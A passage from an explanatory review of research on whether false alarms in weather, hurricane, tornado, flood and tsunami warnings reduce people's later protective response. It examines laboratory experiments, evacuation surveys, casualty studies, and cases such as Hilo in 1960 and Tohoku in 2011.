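| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 | 1.16 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 | 1.17 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 | 1.00 | 2.76 |

Compliance in the table rises at first, stays level between the 20% and 30% thresholds, and then falls sharply. If only false alarms mattered, it would rise all the way down the table. Among students who saw only the advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to compliance, trust or the quality of decisions. Adding the probability of freezing to the advice helped more than raising the threshold did.

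The trade-off between false alarms and missed events probably explains much of this. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% removed 11 false alarms but left four more freezing nights without advice to salt. The FAR fell by only four points, because the aid also gave fewer correct recommendations. The advice also became worse, because the aid now recommended against salting on nights when salting was worth the money. At the 40% threshold, it failed to recommend salt on 11 of the 18 freezing nights. LeClerc suggests that missed events may be why the quality of students' decisions stopped improving at this threshold. Missed events could also have lowered compliance, and students may have noticed that the advice was costing them money.

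Poor advice could also explain the low compliance at the 10% threshold, where the aid recommended salt on nights when it was not worth buying, but LeClerc's figures make this less likely. A student who always followed the advice would have had the same expected cost, $962.50 a night, under the 10% and 30% thresholds, so the two sets of advice were equally good overall. The 10% advice erred towards false alarms and the 30% advice towards missed events, and students complied significantly less with the 10% advice. This is probably the experiment's best evidence for a false alarm effect, though the aid may also have seemed too indiscriminate to be useful, since it advised salt on 56 nights out of 60.

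LeClerc and Joslyn's own interpretation of the result is modest. In PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), a press release about the article, they call false alarms "a subtle contributing factor" in people's failure to heed weather warnings. In their study, students gave their highest average trust rating at the 40% threshold, where they followed the advice least. A forecaster who judged the four policies by a trust survey would therefore have thought that one the most successful.

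### Does lost trust come back?

If a forecaster with a bad record improves, whether listeners notice depends partly on how they weigh old errors against new ones. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues examined this by dividing the first nine seasons into three periods. False alarms in the first three seasons lowered offers in the tenth about as much as those in the seventh to ninth. When no warning was in force, however, recent missed events influenced offers more than early ones did. The researchers did not preregister this analysis, so it is more tentative than their main result.

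Their data support a narrower claim than their conclusion that trust in warnings, once lost, does not return. Someone who believes the forecasting system has not changed ought to give its early errors full weight, just as a false alarm in the first year of the flood example counts exactly as much as one in the fifth. In this experiment the system did not change until the tenth season, and nobody told participants when it did, so the result cannot show how people would respond to an improvement they could observe.

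Hembach-Stunden and colleagues cite a 2012 article by Joslyn and LeClerc, which concluded that people who start with inaccurate forecasts remain distrustful after the forecasts improve. LeClerc's dissertation reports an experiment on this, using an earlier version of the road-salting task. Students received 60 nights of fairly accurate temperature forecasts, wrong by 3.3°F on average, and 60 nights of poor ones, wrong by 6.5°F. The accurate forecasts came first in half of the conditions and second in the other half. Students who received the accurate forecasts first rated their trust in them at 2.86 on average on a five-point scale, while those who received the poor forecasts first rated their trust in the same accurate forecasts at 2.36.

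Students also made worse decisions with the accurate forecasts if they had seen the poor ones first. Compared with the best possible policy, they lost about $111 a night with the accurate forecasts when they saw them first and $169 when they saw them second. Many students had spent their virtual budgets before the end, but neither this nor fatigue was probably the main cause, since both should also have increased losses with the poor forecasts in the second half. Those losses were about the same in either half, at $420 a night for students who saw the poor forecasts first and $412 for those who saw them second.

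LeClerc overstates the result in writing that trust, once lost, could not be regained. Students who started with poor forecasts rated their trust in them at 2.02, and that rating rose by 0.34 points when accuracy improved, about 40% of the way to the rating of students who had begun with good forecasts. Sixty simulated nights produced a partial recovery, and a longer run might have produced more. The experiment also covered errors in general, including forecasts that were too warm as well as too cold, so it does not isolate the effect of false alarms.

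### Points, quick answers and a forecaster without motives

In all these experiments, a mistake lost participants only points or a few pounds or dollars. A family that ignores a real tornado warning may die, and one that obeys a hurricane evacuation order may spend several nights in a motel and lose a week's wages. Higher stakes can push behaviour either way. When the possible loss is very large, protection is worthwhile even for people who doubt the warner, which should weaken the false alarm effect. When the response is expensive, as evacuation is, less doubt is enough to keep people at home. The size of the effect in these experiments is therefore a poor guide to how many more people would stay home after real false alarms.

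Participants also got much better feedback than people get in ordinary life. They learned within seconds whether the season had been extreme or the night had been freezing, and nobody could dispute the answer. The surveys of tornado-prone areas, by contrast, found that people's impressions of the local FAR are almost unrelated to the official record. People cannot learn from a false alarm they do not notice, so the experiments may overstate how much an official record affects the public. They may also understate the effect of one widely publicised failure, which people remember and retell for years.

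The forecaster in these experiments was a computer model or an anonymous aid. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues told participants that a model generated the forecasts, and LeClerc's students worked with software. Participants could think the forecaster inaccurate, but they had no reason to suspect it of seeking attention, money or influence. Breznitz's question of whether an explanation can restore credibility hardly applies here, because participants had no one to forgive or accuse.

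In the flood example, a resident's suspicion of the service would affect their belief before its first warning. Someone who thought the service exaggerated floods to protect its budget might start with a 20% belief that its warnings were genuine, and five false alarms would reduce that to 13%. Someone who admired the service and started at 90% would still be at 84%. Both heard the same five warnings and reasoned correctly from them, so if a survey found that one trusted the service and the other dismissed it, the false alarms could not explain the difference.

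## What happened after false tornado, hurricane and flood warnings

In the summer of 1996, South Carolina's governor twice ordered almost the same stretch of coast to evacuate, first as Hurricane Bertha approached and then as Hurricane Fran did. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead, though South Carolina had some wind damage. The two orders roughly resembled the laboratory experiments because the same residents heard the same instruction from the same official twice, but a wrong choice could now endanger them instead of only losing them points.

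### Two evacuation orders in one summer

Less than two weeks after Fran, the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter and their assistants interviewed 271 residents at the entrances of large grocery and discount stores in Hilton Head and Myrtle Beach. In *Crying Wolf*, a talk about the results, Dow (1998) reported that 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran, and that 76% had made the same choice both times. If these figures all describe the same people, about 21% stayed for Bertha and left for Fran, while only about 3% left for Bertha and stayed for Fran. A strong cry-wolf effect should have made that last group much larger, because people who found their first trip unnecessary would have stayed the next time.

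Fran was the stronger storm, however, so more people would probably have left for it anyway. Measuring the false alarm's effect would require knowing how many people would have left for Fran if Bertha had never come, which nobody could observe. If 70% would have left, for example, then the false alarm kept ten people in a hundred at home, even though more people left for Fran than for Bertha.

Dow and Cutter therefore relied partly on the reasons residents gave. When asked whether they would leave for another hurricane, 48% said it would depend, about a third said yes and 21% said no. Only a few of those who said no mentioned earlier false alarms, with comments such as "Government leaders cried wolf too often". More of them thought their house was safe. Also, 81% of this group had stayed home for both storms, so a needless evacuation could not have put them off. Dow concluded that false alarms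 had played only a minor role.

Only 6–8% of the residents interviewed named the governor's office as their most reliable source, compared with 15–18% for the Weather Channel, a cable station. Among people whose decision about evacuating would depend on circumstances, fewer than 2% said it would depend on official orders. Dow and Cutter thought officials had lost significant credibility, but without interviews from before Bertha they could not show that the false alarms had caused the loss. If they were right, trust fell but evacuation changed little, because people had other ways to judge the storm.

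The researchers later followed some Myrtle Beach area residents through more storms. In Dow and Cutter (2000), *South Carolina's Response to Hurricane Floyd*, 123 people from Horry County reported what they had done in each of six hurricanes.

| Hurricane | Date | Maximum wind (mph) | Evacuated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertha | July 1996 | 115 | 38% |
| Fran | August–September 1996 | 121 | 46% |
| Bonnie | August 1998 | 115 | 44% |
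| Dennis | August–September 1999 | 104 | 17% |
| Floyd | September 1999 | 155 | 84% |
| Irene | October 1999 | 109 | 7% |

Hurricanes Bertha and Bonnie had the same maximum wind speed, and slightly more people evacuated for Bonnie, even though Bertha and Fran had both already missed them. After more near misses, 84% evacuated for Floyd. People seem to have responded much more to the strength of each storm than to the outcome of the previous one.

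Irene is the only storm in the table that might suggest otherwise. It came a month after the Floyd evacuation, when a 100-mile drive sometimes took more than 15 hours. Almost everybody stayed, even though Irene's winds were not much weaker than Bertha's. But Irene had weakened to a tropical storm by landfall, which may be enough to explain why people stayed.

The 84% evacuation rate is also too high for Horry County as a whole. A telephone survey that Dow and Cutter ran at the same time found that 62% of residents had evacuated for Hurricane Floyd. People who kept answering hurricane questionnaires were probably unusually concerned about hurricanes, so false alarms may have been less likely to discourage them from leaving.

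Residents can also grow tired of evacuating for reasons that have little to do with false alarms. When Hurricane Dorian approached in 2019, people in Hilton Head told the mayor they were tired of leaving and wanted to ride this one out, according to Claims Journal's *Southeast Officials Worry About Storm Evacuation Fatigue* (2019). The warning for an earlier hurricane, Matthew, was not a false alarm, since that storm brought hurricane-force winds to the island. But officials then kept evacuees away for days, while neighbours who had stayed posted pictures of undamaged houses. Someone who stays home because of that experience may fully believe the forecast and still think leaving isn't worth the trouble.

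### Deaths and injuries where false alarms are common

Hurricane forecasts give people days to watch the storm's track on television. Tornado warnings give them minutes, and the evidence for a false alarm effect is stronger there. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to test whether tornadoes kill and injure more people in areas with a higher FAR. They did. A rise of one standard deviation in an area's FAR, a typical difference between areas, went with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more expected injuries. The ranges reflect different ways of calculating the FAR, over larger or smaller areas and longer or shorter periods, and the effect appeared with all of them. (Trainor and colleagues quote a higher range, 29–40%, from an earlier article by the same two economists.)

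The study covers more than 20,000 tornadoes and does not rely on people's own accounts of what they did. It also measures deaths, which warnings are meant to prevent. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe how anyone responded to a warning. They compared places with similar tornadoes, adjusting for factors such as storm intensity and the length of advance warning, and inferred that people in high-FAR areas had sheltered less. If those areas also differed in some way the model did not include, such as how quickly ambulances arrive, that could explain the difference in deaths instead.

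Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and warning lead times had effects of about the same size on casualties. They concluded that the weather service could not save lives by accepting more missed tornadoes in return for fewer false alarms, or the reverse. So even if false alarms affect casualties as much as they estimate, forecasters should not necessarily warn less. They did find a benefit from better forecasting, estimating that the decline in the national false-alarm ratio over the period cut deaths by 4–11%.

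*Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties* (Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima, 2025) found a similar pattern in 127 Japanese municipalities hit by the floods of 2018, which killed or injured more than 700 people. Municipalities with a higher FAR had more deaths, more injuries and greater losses of buildings and other general assets, but not clearly greater crop losses. A false alarm effect would produce roughly this result, since people who trust a warning can drive their cars uphill and sandbag their doors but cannot move their crops.

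The study's weakness is its FAR data. Japan publishes almost no records of individual warnings, so Kotani and colleagues gave every municipality the FAR of its prefecture, and there were only four prefectures. Any other difference between the four, such as steeper hills or older residents, could produce the same result. The four figures also came from warnings during the 2018 floods, so the researchers had to assume that earlier warnings had been about equally accurate. The study therefore compares damage with the accuracy of warnings in the same disaster, and it provides little evidence of what residents had learned beforehand.

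### Who took shelter

Trainor and colleagues studied behaviour more directly. In a telephone survey after 17 weather events, they asked people what they had done in response to the storm, and compared the answers with the county's false alarm ratio (FAR) over about three years. People in counties with a higher FAR were less likely to have taken any action (regression coefficient −0.020) and less likely to have sheltered as opposed to doing nothing (−0.049).

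Each coefficient is the change in the log odds for a one-point rise in FAR. A ten-point rise, say from 70% to 80%, multiplies the odds of taking any action by e^(−0.20), or 0.82, and the odds of sheltering by e^(−0.49), or 0.61. If 80 of 100 people would act at the lower FAR, about 77 would act at the higher one. Among 100 people who either shelter or do nothing, the number sheltering would fall from 80 to about 71. Counties often differ by more than ten points, so if false alarms caused the drop in sheltering, the effect would be very serious.

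Lim and colleagues studied a similar question through online surveys in the southeastern states and got a different result. Neither a county's recorded FAR nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether people had acted on a tornado alert. A statistically insignificant result can still be consistent with a large effect if the estimate is imprecise, so the table rescales the coefficients from both studies to a ten-point rise in FAR and gives 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

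| Study and measure | Action | Change in odds for a ten-point rise | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues, recorded FAR | Any action | −18% | −29% to −6% |
| Trainor and colleagues, recorded FAR | Seeking information or protecting property | −24% | −38% to −5% |
| Trainor and colleagues, recorded FAR | Sheltering | −39% | −52% to −22% |
| Lim and colleagues, recorded FAR, surveys 1 and 2 | Any action | +6% | −3% to +15% |
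| Lim and colleagues, recorded FAR, surveys 3 and 4 | Any action | +3% | −6% to +13% |
| Lim and colleagues, perceived FAR, all surveys | Any action | +8% | +4% to +13% |

The southeastern surveys were precise enough to detect an effect the size of Trainor's, since an 18% fall in the odds of acting lies well outside both intervals for recorded FAR. The two studies therefore conflict, at least on whether people do anything at all, and small samples don't explain the conflict. Lim and colleagues did not analyse sheltering separately, so people in high-FAR counties may still have responded, but with something less protective, such as looking out of the window.

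The problem may be that Trainor and colleagues compared so few places. Everyone interviewed after the same storm lived in the same county and so had the same recorded FAR. The 804 respondents therefore provide only about 17 independent comparisons of FAR, and an ordinary regression that treats them as 804 overstates how certain the result is.

With so few counties, differences between the storms matter a great deal. One of the 17 was a violent tornado in Riley County, Kansas, which supplied 91 of the interviews. Two were false alarms, and one, in the Bronx, was a tornado that came without a warning. The regression controlled for people's age, family, trust and experience of tornadoes, but not the strength of the storm they had just been through. If the most frightening storms hit counties with low FARs, people there would have sheltered more whatever they thought of earlier warnings. The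 FAR also included the year of the storm, so a false alarm that gave people little reason to shelter would also have raised the county's FAR.

Trainor and colleagues called their result the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between FAR and protective behaviour, but urged significant caution in interpreting it. In their data, households without an emergency plan had 54% lower odds of acting than households with one. A 38-point rise in FAR was associated with about the same reduction.

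### When people believe there have been many false alarms

The recorded FAR can affect people only if they notice it in some way, so a more direct test is whether people who think false alarms are common behave differently from people who think they are rare. The results of this test also conflict with one another.

Ripberger and colleagues surveyed residents of a tornado-prone region, and the results fit the cry-wolf hypothesis. People who thought the warning system was inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and people who trusted the agency less were less likely to say they would protect themselves in response to a hypothetical warning. How accurate people thought the system was depended partly on its actual record in their area.

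Ripberger's chain does not contradict Lim's finding that a county's recorded FAR predicted nothing, because every link in a chain can be real while the overall effect is small. Suppose recorded FAR had a correlation of 0.3 with perceived FAR, perceived FAR a correlation of −0.3 with trust, and trust a correlation of 0.3 with the intended response. If recorded FAR affected the response only through these steps, its correlation with the response would be −0.027, which few surveys could distinguish from zero.

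It is harder to reconcile with Lim's result for perceived FAR, which had the opposite sign. Each extra point of perceived FAR multiplied the odds of having acted by 1.008, so people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have protected themselves. People who rated warnings as more accurate were also more likely to have protected themselves, and their odds were about 15–18% higher for every ten points.

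There are ordinary explanations for the seemingly odd finding that believing in false alarms and believing in accuracy both go with action. People who follow storms closely may notice both the hits and the false alarms, and also be quicker to take shelter. Taking shelter could also make people more likely to remember that no tornado came than if they had slept through the siren. Lim and colleagues asked about false alarms and past action in the same questionnaire, so they could not tell which came first.

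They also asked people how false alarms affected their later response. After a false alarm, 57.9% said they were more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, and 49.5% said they were more likely to prepare. But 44.3% said they were more critical of future warnings, 38.3% said they were more likely to second-guess them, and 55% said they would look for more information before deciding whether to act. The shares who said they would listen more and who said they were more critical add up to more than 100%, so some people must have given both answers, which are compatible. In the laboratory, too, people who distrusted an alarm usually checked it if they could.

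These answers are a weak guide to behaviour, because most people are reluctant to tell a researcher that they would ignore a tornado warning. Lim and colleagues also asked why people had failed to act in the past. The most common answer, given by 1,341 participants, was that they had not believed the storm was a threat. Another 868 said that earlier experience, which could include false alarms, had indicated they were not in danger, and 459 said they had not believed the alert was accurate. Participants cited doubt about the alert less often than doubt about the danger, though repeated false alarms might encourage either.

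Other tornado surveys, as summarised by Lim and colleagues, had mixed results. Jauernic and Van Den Broeke found that people who perceived a higher FAR were less likely to seek shelter. Lindell and colleagues found that people with more experience of false alarms were very slightly less likely to expect to shelter immediately, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Two recent surveys of Japanese flood warnings show the same disagreement. In one, *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* (2026), Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues questioned 997 residents of Kyushu, a rainy region in south-west Japan where local flood warnings are frequent. Residents' perceived FAR was unrelated to their municipality's recorded FAR, as in the southeastern United States. But people who perceived more false alarms were significantly less likely to evacuate.

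The link was weaker among people who felt pleased or at ease after a false alarm. Their good mood may have protected them against the cry-wolf effect, but trust could also explain the result, because people who trusted the Japan Meteorological Agency also felt better about false alarms. Watanabe and colleagues suggest that officials present a false alarm as a practice swing in baseball instead of a swing and a miss. That would not help much if trust kept people responding and the good mood was only a by-product.

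Matsuda, Kotani and Onishi (2025), in *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions*, found that the perceived false alarm ratio had no significant effect on any kind of protective action. They surveyed 419 residents of Chiba, near Tokyo, about a heavy-rain warning during a tropical storm in 2023. They used propensity scores to compare residents who were alike in their recorded characteristics but differed in whether they had perceived a high false alarm ratio before the storm.

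The Chiba survey was less than half the size of the Kyushu one, so it could have missed a modest effect. Slight doubt should also deter people more from leaving home at night in heavy rain than from checking the river level on a phone. That might explain an effect on evacuation in Kyushu and none on protective action in general. It would not explain why Chiba showed no effect on evacuation either, unless too few people there left home for the survey to detect one.

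### Why the studies disagree

A county's false alarm ratio (FAR) is a crude measure of the false alarms its residents have experienced. Two neighbours may have experienced different warnings if one commutes to the next county, and a family that moved in last spring is assigned the same FAR as one that has lived there for decades. Watanabe and colleagues raise the same problem in Japan, where a flood warning covers a whole municipality but people judge it by the river near their house. Errors of this kind usually hide a real effect, so they can help explain why Lim and colleagues found no effect, but they don't explain the effect that Trainor and colleagues found.

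Differences between places can bias these comparisons in either direction. The southeastern United States has many weak, short-lived tornadoes, which are hard to warn of accurately, and many mobile homes, in which people are more likely to die. A nationwide comparison that doesn't allow for such differences could therefore find more deaths where the false alarm ratio (FAR) is high, even if false alarms had no effect on how people responded to warnings. A comparison within the Southeast avoids some of this problem, which may be one reason Lim's results were closer to zero.

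The studies also measure different kinds of response. Ripberger and colleagues asked what people would do, Trainor and colleagues asked what they had done within the past month, and Lim and colleagues asked about an alert that could have been years earlier. Stated intentions have some value, but Hurricane Floyd was a weak test of whether people do what they say. Of the Horry County residents who said in 1998 that their next decision would depend on the severity of the storm, 85% left for Floyd. However, Floyd was so severe that 84% of the whole group left, so almost any stated intention would have looked accurate.

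Nobody knows how the 89% of sampled households that Trainor and colleagues did not interview would have answered. The two Horry County figures for Floyd, 84% in the mail survey and 62% in the telephone survey, show how much results can depend on who replies. The 22-point gap between them is larger than most of the effects in dispute. If people who have stopped listening to warnings also refuse to be interviewed, surveys will miss the people the cry-wolf hypothesis is about.

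Hurricanes, floods and tornadoes give people different chances to check a warning. The residents Dow studied could watch the Weather Channel, and in 1999 a third of the Horry County group left it on all day when a hurricane was near. They could lose faith in the governor and still evacuate because they had seen the storm's track themselves. Someone who hears a tornado siren at three in the morning has much less information, so the reputations of the hazard and the warner may matter more. If so, the South Carolina findings and those of Simmons and Sutter could both be right.

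Reviews of this literature often make it sound more settled than it is. In 2026 Wellington, New Zealand, ordered evacuations for a large swell that did only limited damage, and some people asked whether the warning had been an overreaction. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick, in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*, replied that research generally finds people respond no less to later warnings as long as they understand the basis for them. That is a fair summary of the older hurricane studies, but Simmons and Sutter's casualty figures suggest that false alarms do reduce response. None of the tornado or flood surveys described here tested whether understanding the basis for a warning affects how people respond to later ones.

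### How could people respond to a record they do not notice?

In Trainor's survey, a county's recorded false alarm ratio (FAR) predicted whether people sheltered, but perceived FAR did not. Recorded FAR was weakly correlated with perceived FAR (0.075), which was in turn weakly correlated with sheltering (−0.026). The product of these two correlations is −0.002, about 1% of the correlation of −0.196 between recorded FAR and sheltering. Residents' answers to the survey's question about false alarms therefore do not capture whatever connects a county's record to their behaviour.

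The survey question may be flawed, because people disagree about what counts as a false alarm. A woman who says false alarms are rare because she doesn't blame the forecaster may still remember spending three evenings in the basement for nothing, and be slower to take shelter at the next warning. In that case, the false alarm effect is real, but the survey measured the wrong belief.

People might also pick up habits without forming any opinion about forecasts. If half the street stopped going to the shelter after a run of false alarms ten years ago, a new family may copy them without ever having heard one. Local officials and broadcasters could also respond to a poor record, for example by sounding sirens later or interrupting programmes less often. Residents would then take less action because the warning reached them late or sounded less urgent, even if they trusted warnings as much as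 before.

The simplest explanation is that the FAR was correlated with something else about the 17 counties that affected sheltering, such as how frightening their latest storm had been. This is probably the best explanation of most of Trainor's result, because the link disappeared when Lim and colleagues looked at far more counties. It is a less convincing explanation of Simmons and Sutter's result, because they compared thousands of tornadoes and allowed for their intensity. A modest false alarm effect on responses to tornado warnings therefore remains plausible, but there is not enough evidence for an effect as large as Trainor's 39% fall in the odds of sheltering.

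A stronger test would follow the same households as their local FAR changed and compare each household's behavior before and after. The weather service appears to have raised its warning threshold after 2011, which would have allowed such a test. If false alarms had been keeping people from taking shelter, sheltering should have increased most where the FAR fell most. None of these studies followed households through the change. The result would have been hard to interpret anyway, because those same places would also have had more tornadoes without a warning.

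## Tsunami warnings and the effect of missed events

After most tsunami warnings the waves are too small to hurt anyone, and a coastal resident may experience only one disaster in a lifetime. *津波避難時の行動・意識に関する調査*, a collection of surveys by Japan's Cabinet Office on how people behave during tsunami evacuations, lists 25 earthquakes between 1980 and 2010 for which the national weather agency issued a tsunami warning. In 20 of them, nobody died or went missing. In nine, the highest recorded wave was under 15 centimetres or no gauge recorded a wave. Someone who ignored every warning would nearly always have been safe, but the list also includes the earthquakes of May 1983 and July 1993, which left 104 and 230 people dead or missing.

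### Hilo, May 1960

In 1946 a tsunami struck Hilo, a town on the island of Hawaii, without warning and killed 96 people there. The town had sirens by 22 May 1960, when a huge earthquake in Chile sent another tsunami across the Pacific. It reached Hilo about 15 hours later. *Personal Accounts from Survivors of the Hilo Tsunamis of 1946 and 1960* (Johnston, 2003) reconstructs the night from agency logs. Scientists in Honolulu issued a warning at 6:47 p.m., and the sirens first sounded at 8:35 p.m. The most destructive wave hit the town just after 1 a.m. and killed 61 people.

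Roy Lachman, Maurice Tatsuoka and William Bonk interviewed 327 adults from the affected area and published their results in *Science* in 1961. About 95% had heard the siren, but 60% had not left before the wave came. Of the 294 who described their response to the siren, 131 waited for more information, 94 left and 44 carried on as usual.

Almost everyone said they knew what the siren meant, but they disagreed about what to do. Until a few months earlier, the first siren meant a warning was in force, the second that people should leave, and the third that the wave was about to arrive. Under the new system a single siren meant "leave now", but many people stayed at home waiting for a second. Lachman recalls in the Association for Psychological Science's *Lost in Translation* that the telephone book, the official guide to the signal, called it an "alert" and gave no instructions.

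People waiting for more information then heard radio stations report that the wave had been only three feet high in Tahiti, and some listeners went to bed. But reefs and steep offshore slopes protect Tahiti, so even a three-foot wave there was a bad sign for Hawaii. Civil defence staff also misjudged the danger and stayed in their headquarters, about 100 yards from the bay, until roughly ten minutes before the largest wave.

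Some families thought they had heard a false alarm. An earlier Chilean earthquake had led to an alert the day before, but only a small wave had reached Hilo. One survivor told interviewers that her husband had dismissed the real warning with "it's just another false alarm". Another had brought her parents to her house after the siren, but at about eleven her father insisted on going back to their shop because he also thought it was a false alarm. These interviews took place more than 35 years later, and only 22 of them concerned the 1960 tsunami, so we cannot tell from them how common this belief was. Lachman blames the unclear signal and the report from Tahiti, and does not mention false alarms. Far more people waited for information than ignored the siren, so confusion probably kept more of them at home than disbelief did.

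### Hawaii's evacuations of 1986 and 1994

On 7 May 1986, after a magnitude 8.0 earthquake in the Aleutian Islands, officials evacuated Hawaii's coasts and sent schoolchildren and state employees home. Traffic jammed, and thousands of people, many in their cars, were still in the danger zone when the first waves were due, according to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Isle response hard to predict* (2004). The tsunami arrived when expected but did not flood the land.

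A scientist at the warning centre insisted that the 1986 tsunami "was the real thing," according to a news report carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, but much of the public disagreed. Bernard and Titov (2015), in *Evolution of tsunami warning systems and products*, recall angry residents, frustrated business owners and a warning centre with a reputation for ineptitude. They define a false alarm as an evacuation followed by a tsunami that floods nothing, so the 1986 event counts as one even though the waves were real.

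The Tsunami Hazard Mitigation Federal/State Working Group reported in its *Tsunami Hazard Mitigation Implementation Plan* (1996) that Hawaii had evacuated coastal areas for 20 warnings since 1948, and that no damaging tsunami had followed 15 of them. That is a false alarm ratio of 75%, about the same as for US tornado warnings, but each tsunami false alarm costs far more. The state estimated that the 1986 evacuation cost $30–40 million in lost business. If every evacuation cost that much, false alarms would cost Hawaii roughly $100 million for each damaging tsunami.

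The working group also wrote that false alarms seriously undermined the credibility of warnings, but it had limited evidence on public opinion. After another false alarm, on 4 October 1994, a survey of 14 West Coast communities found that 71% thought officials had updated information too slowly and more than 30% thought the information was unclear or unusable. People with these complaints about the service may still evacuate at the next warning. *Lessons Learned from past Tsunamis* (McCreery, Weinstein and Kong, 2025) describes several hundred surfers who were in the water in Hawaii when the tsunami arrived that day. They may have stopped believing warnings, but it was also sunny and the surf was rising, which could also explain why they were there.

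Raising the threshold for tsunami warnings in Hawaii could have reduced false alarms, but at the risk of missing a real tsunami. The US agency responsible for the warnings chose to improve its evidence instead. Its forecasters had judged tsunamis mainly from the size of the earthquake, which is a poor guide, and from coastal gauges, whose readings depend heavily on the shape of the local seabed. In 1987 the agency began developing deep-ocean sensors that measure a passing tsunami hours before it reaches a distant coast. Like better radar for tornadoes, these sensors can reduce both false alarms and missed events. In November 2003 readings from two of them indicated a wave of only 0.3 metres for Hawaii, which helped officials avoid a needless evacuation. In March 2011 forecasters used the sensors to predict flooding six hours ahead, and officials ordered an evacuation.

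Officials also changed their advice, and now tell people outside the evacuation zone to stay where they are and people inside it to walk to safety. McCreery and his colleagues advise officials to say "non-destructive tsunami" instead of "false alarm". The new term is more accurate, but it may not satisfy someone who lost a day's wages and wants to know whether leaving was necessary.

In 2004, by contrast, tsunami experts told the Honolulu Star-Bulletin that Hawaii had had too few recent alerts and that people were becoming complacent.

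### Japan before March 2011

The Japan Meteorological Agency began forecasting tsunami heights in 1999. The table shows every tsunami warning before March 2011 that included a height forecast, based on the list by Japan's Cabinet Office.

| Earthquake | Highest forecast | Highest recorded wave |
|---|---|---|
| Near Ishigaki, March 2002 | 2 m | 0.06 m |
| Near Taiwan, March 2002 | 1 m | 0.12 m |
| Tokachi, September 2003 | 2 m | 2.55 m |
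| South-east of Mie, September 2004 | 1 m | 0.93 m |
| Kuril Islands, November 2006 | 2 m | 0.84 m |
| Kuril Islands, January 2007 | 1 m | 0.43 m |
| Near Okinawa, February 2010 | 1 m | 0.13 m |
| Chile, February 2010 | 3 m | 1.28 m |
| Near Chichijima, December 2010 | 1 m | 0.5 m |

In seven of the nine cases, the highest wave was half the forecast or less.

The two Kuril warnings come closest to a natural experiment, because they affected the same coast two months apart. Researchers surveyed residents of high-risk districts in three northern cities. About 80% had heard each warning, but 46.7% evacuated in November and 31.8% in January. Of those who stayed in January, 34.5% said one reason was that the November warning had brought no serious tsunami.

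This is the best measured sign of a false alarm effect in tsunami warnings, but the effect is probably smaller than either figure suggests. The January forecast was for one metre instead of two, which is a good reason for fewer people to leave. People's answers also seem to overstate the effect of November. About 39 of the 170 people asked about January gave November as a reason for staying. If all of them had left, the evacuation rate would have been 55%, higher than in November despite the lower forecast, so some of them would presumably have stayed anyway.

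On 28 February 2010, after an earthquake in Chile, the agency issued its first "major tsunami" warning since 1993, forecasting waves of up to three metres. Itoh, Usami and Kikkawa, in *On the evacuation Public attitudes to the 2010 Chili Tsunami attack*, report that authorities ordered more than 490,000 people to evacuate and advised another 130,000 to do so. The waves arrived about an hour later than forecast. They killed nobody but badly damaged fish and shellfish farms, according to The Japan Times' *Signs of tsunami complacency* (2010).

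In a government survey of areas told to evacuate, 37.5% of residents said they had left. Of those who had heard the warning, 38.6% had expected a wave lower than three metres. They were right, and may have expected this because earlier forecasts had been too high. *Social Correspondences to Urge Residents to Evacuate at Tsunami Arrival* (Kanai and Katada, 2011) found that most evacuees went home once the forecast arrival time had passed, because no wave had come or the first one was small. Returning then is dangerous because later waves can be larger, as they were in Hilo.

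Low evacuation rates in Japan can have causes other than false alarms. In Noshiro, where the 1983 tsunami killed 36 people, fewer than 4% of surveyed residents had evacuated. About 40% of those who heard the warning had not expected a tsunami, and half of this group said the idea had never occurred to them. *住民の避難行動にみる津波防災の現状と課題*, a study of Kesennuma residents by Katada, Kodama and colleagues, found that only 1.7% left for fear of a tsunami after a strong earthquake in May 2003. The Cabinet Office lists no tsunami warning for that earthquake, so disbelief in a warning cannot have kept the rest at home.

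### The underestimate of 11 March 2011

Three minutes after the Tohoku earthquake of March 2011, the Japan Meteorological Agency forecast tsunami waves of three metres for Iwate and Fukushima and six metres for Miyagi. It raised the forecasts at 15:14, and at 15:30 it warned all three prefectures of waves of more than ten metres. Waves of 10–20 metres struck many towns between about 15:20 and 15:35. Power cuts prevented most people from receiving the updates, and about 18,500 people died or went missing.

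This disaster was partly a missed event, because the warning people received was for a smaller tsunami than the one that came. A family behind a five-metre sea wall could reasonably take a forecast of three metres to mean that they were safe.

Ando, Ishida and colleagues (2013) interviewed 150 survivors, most of them in Iwate, for *Interviewing insights regarding the fatalities inflicted by the 2011 Great East Japan Earthquake*. Of these, 52 explained why they had expected a small tsunami, and some gave two reasons. They cited memories of the 1960 tsunami, which had been much lower in Japan than the one in 2011, 27 times. They cited repeated earlier warnings 22 times, nearby breakwaters 17 times and that day's tsunami warning only four times. The Japan Meteorological Agency had issued 15 warnings or lesser alerts in the previous four years.

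About 15% of these survivors cited earlier warnings as a reason for expecting little. The researchers selected the reasons from free conversation and did not try to make the sample representative. Their figures also only partly support their conclusion that many people stayed because of the underestimate, since only four of 52 did, and 42% of all the survivors had received no warning.

False alarms also played a minor role in larger surveys. Yoshii's review of evacuation in 2011, *東日本大震災時の津波避難行動*, reports that roughly 80% of people who received the major tsunami warning thought they should leave or that it might be wise to. About one in seven thought the danger was not serious enough or wanted to watch the sea first. As a reason for not leaving at once, 10.8% of people mentioned past earthquakes that had brought no tsunami. Going home first and going to find or collect relatives were each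 about twice as common. Yoshii concludes that the warning prompted far more people to leave than it held back.

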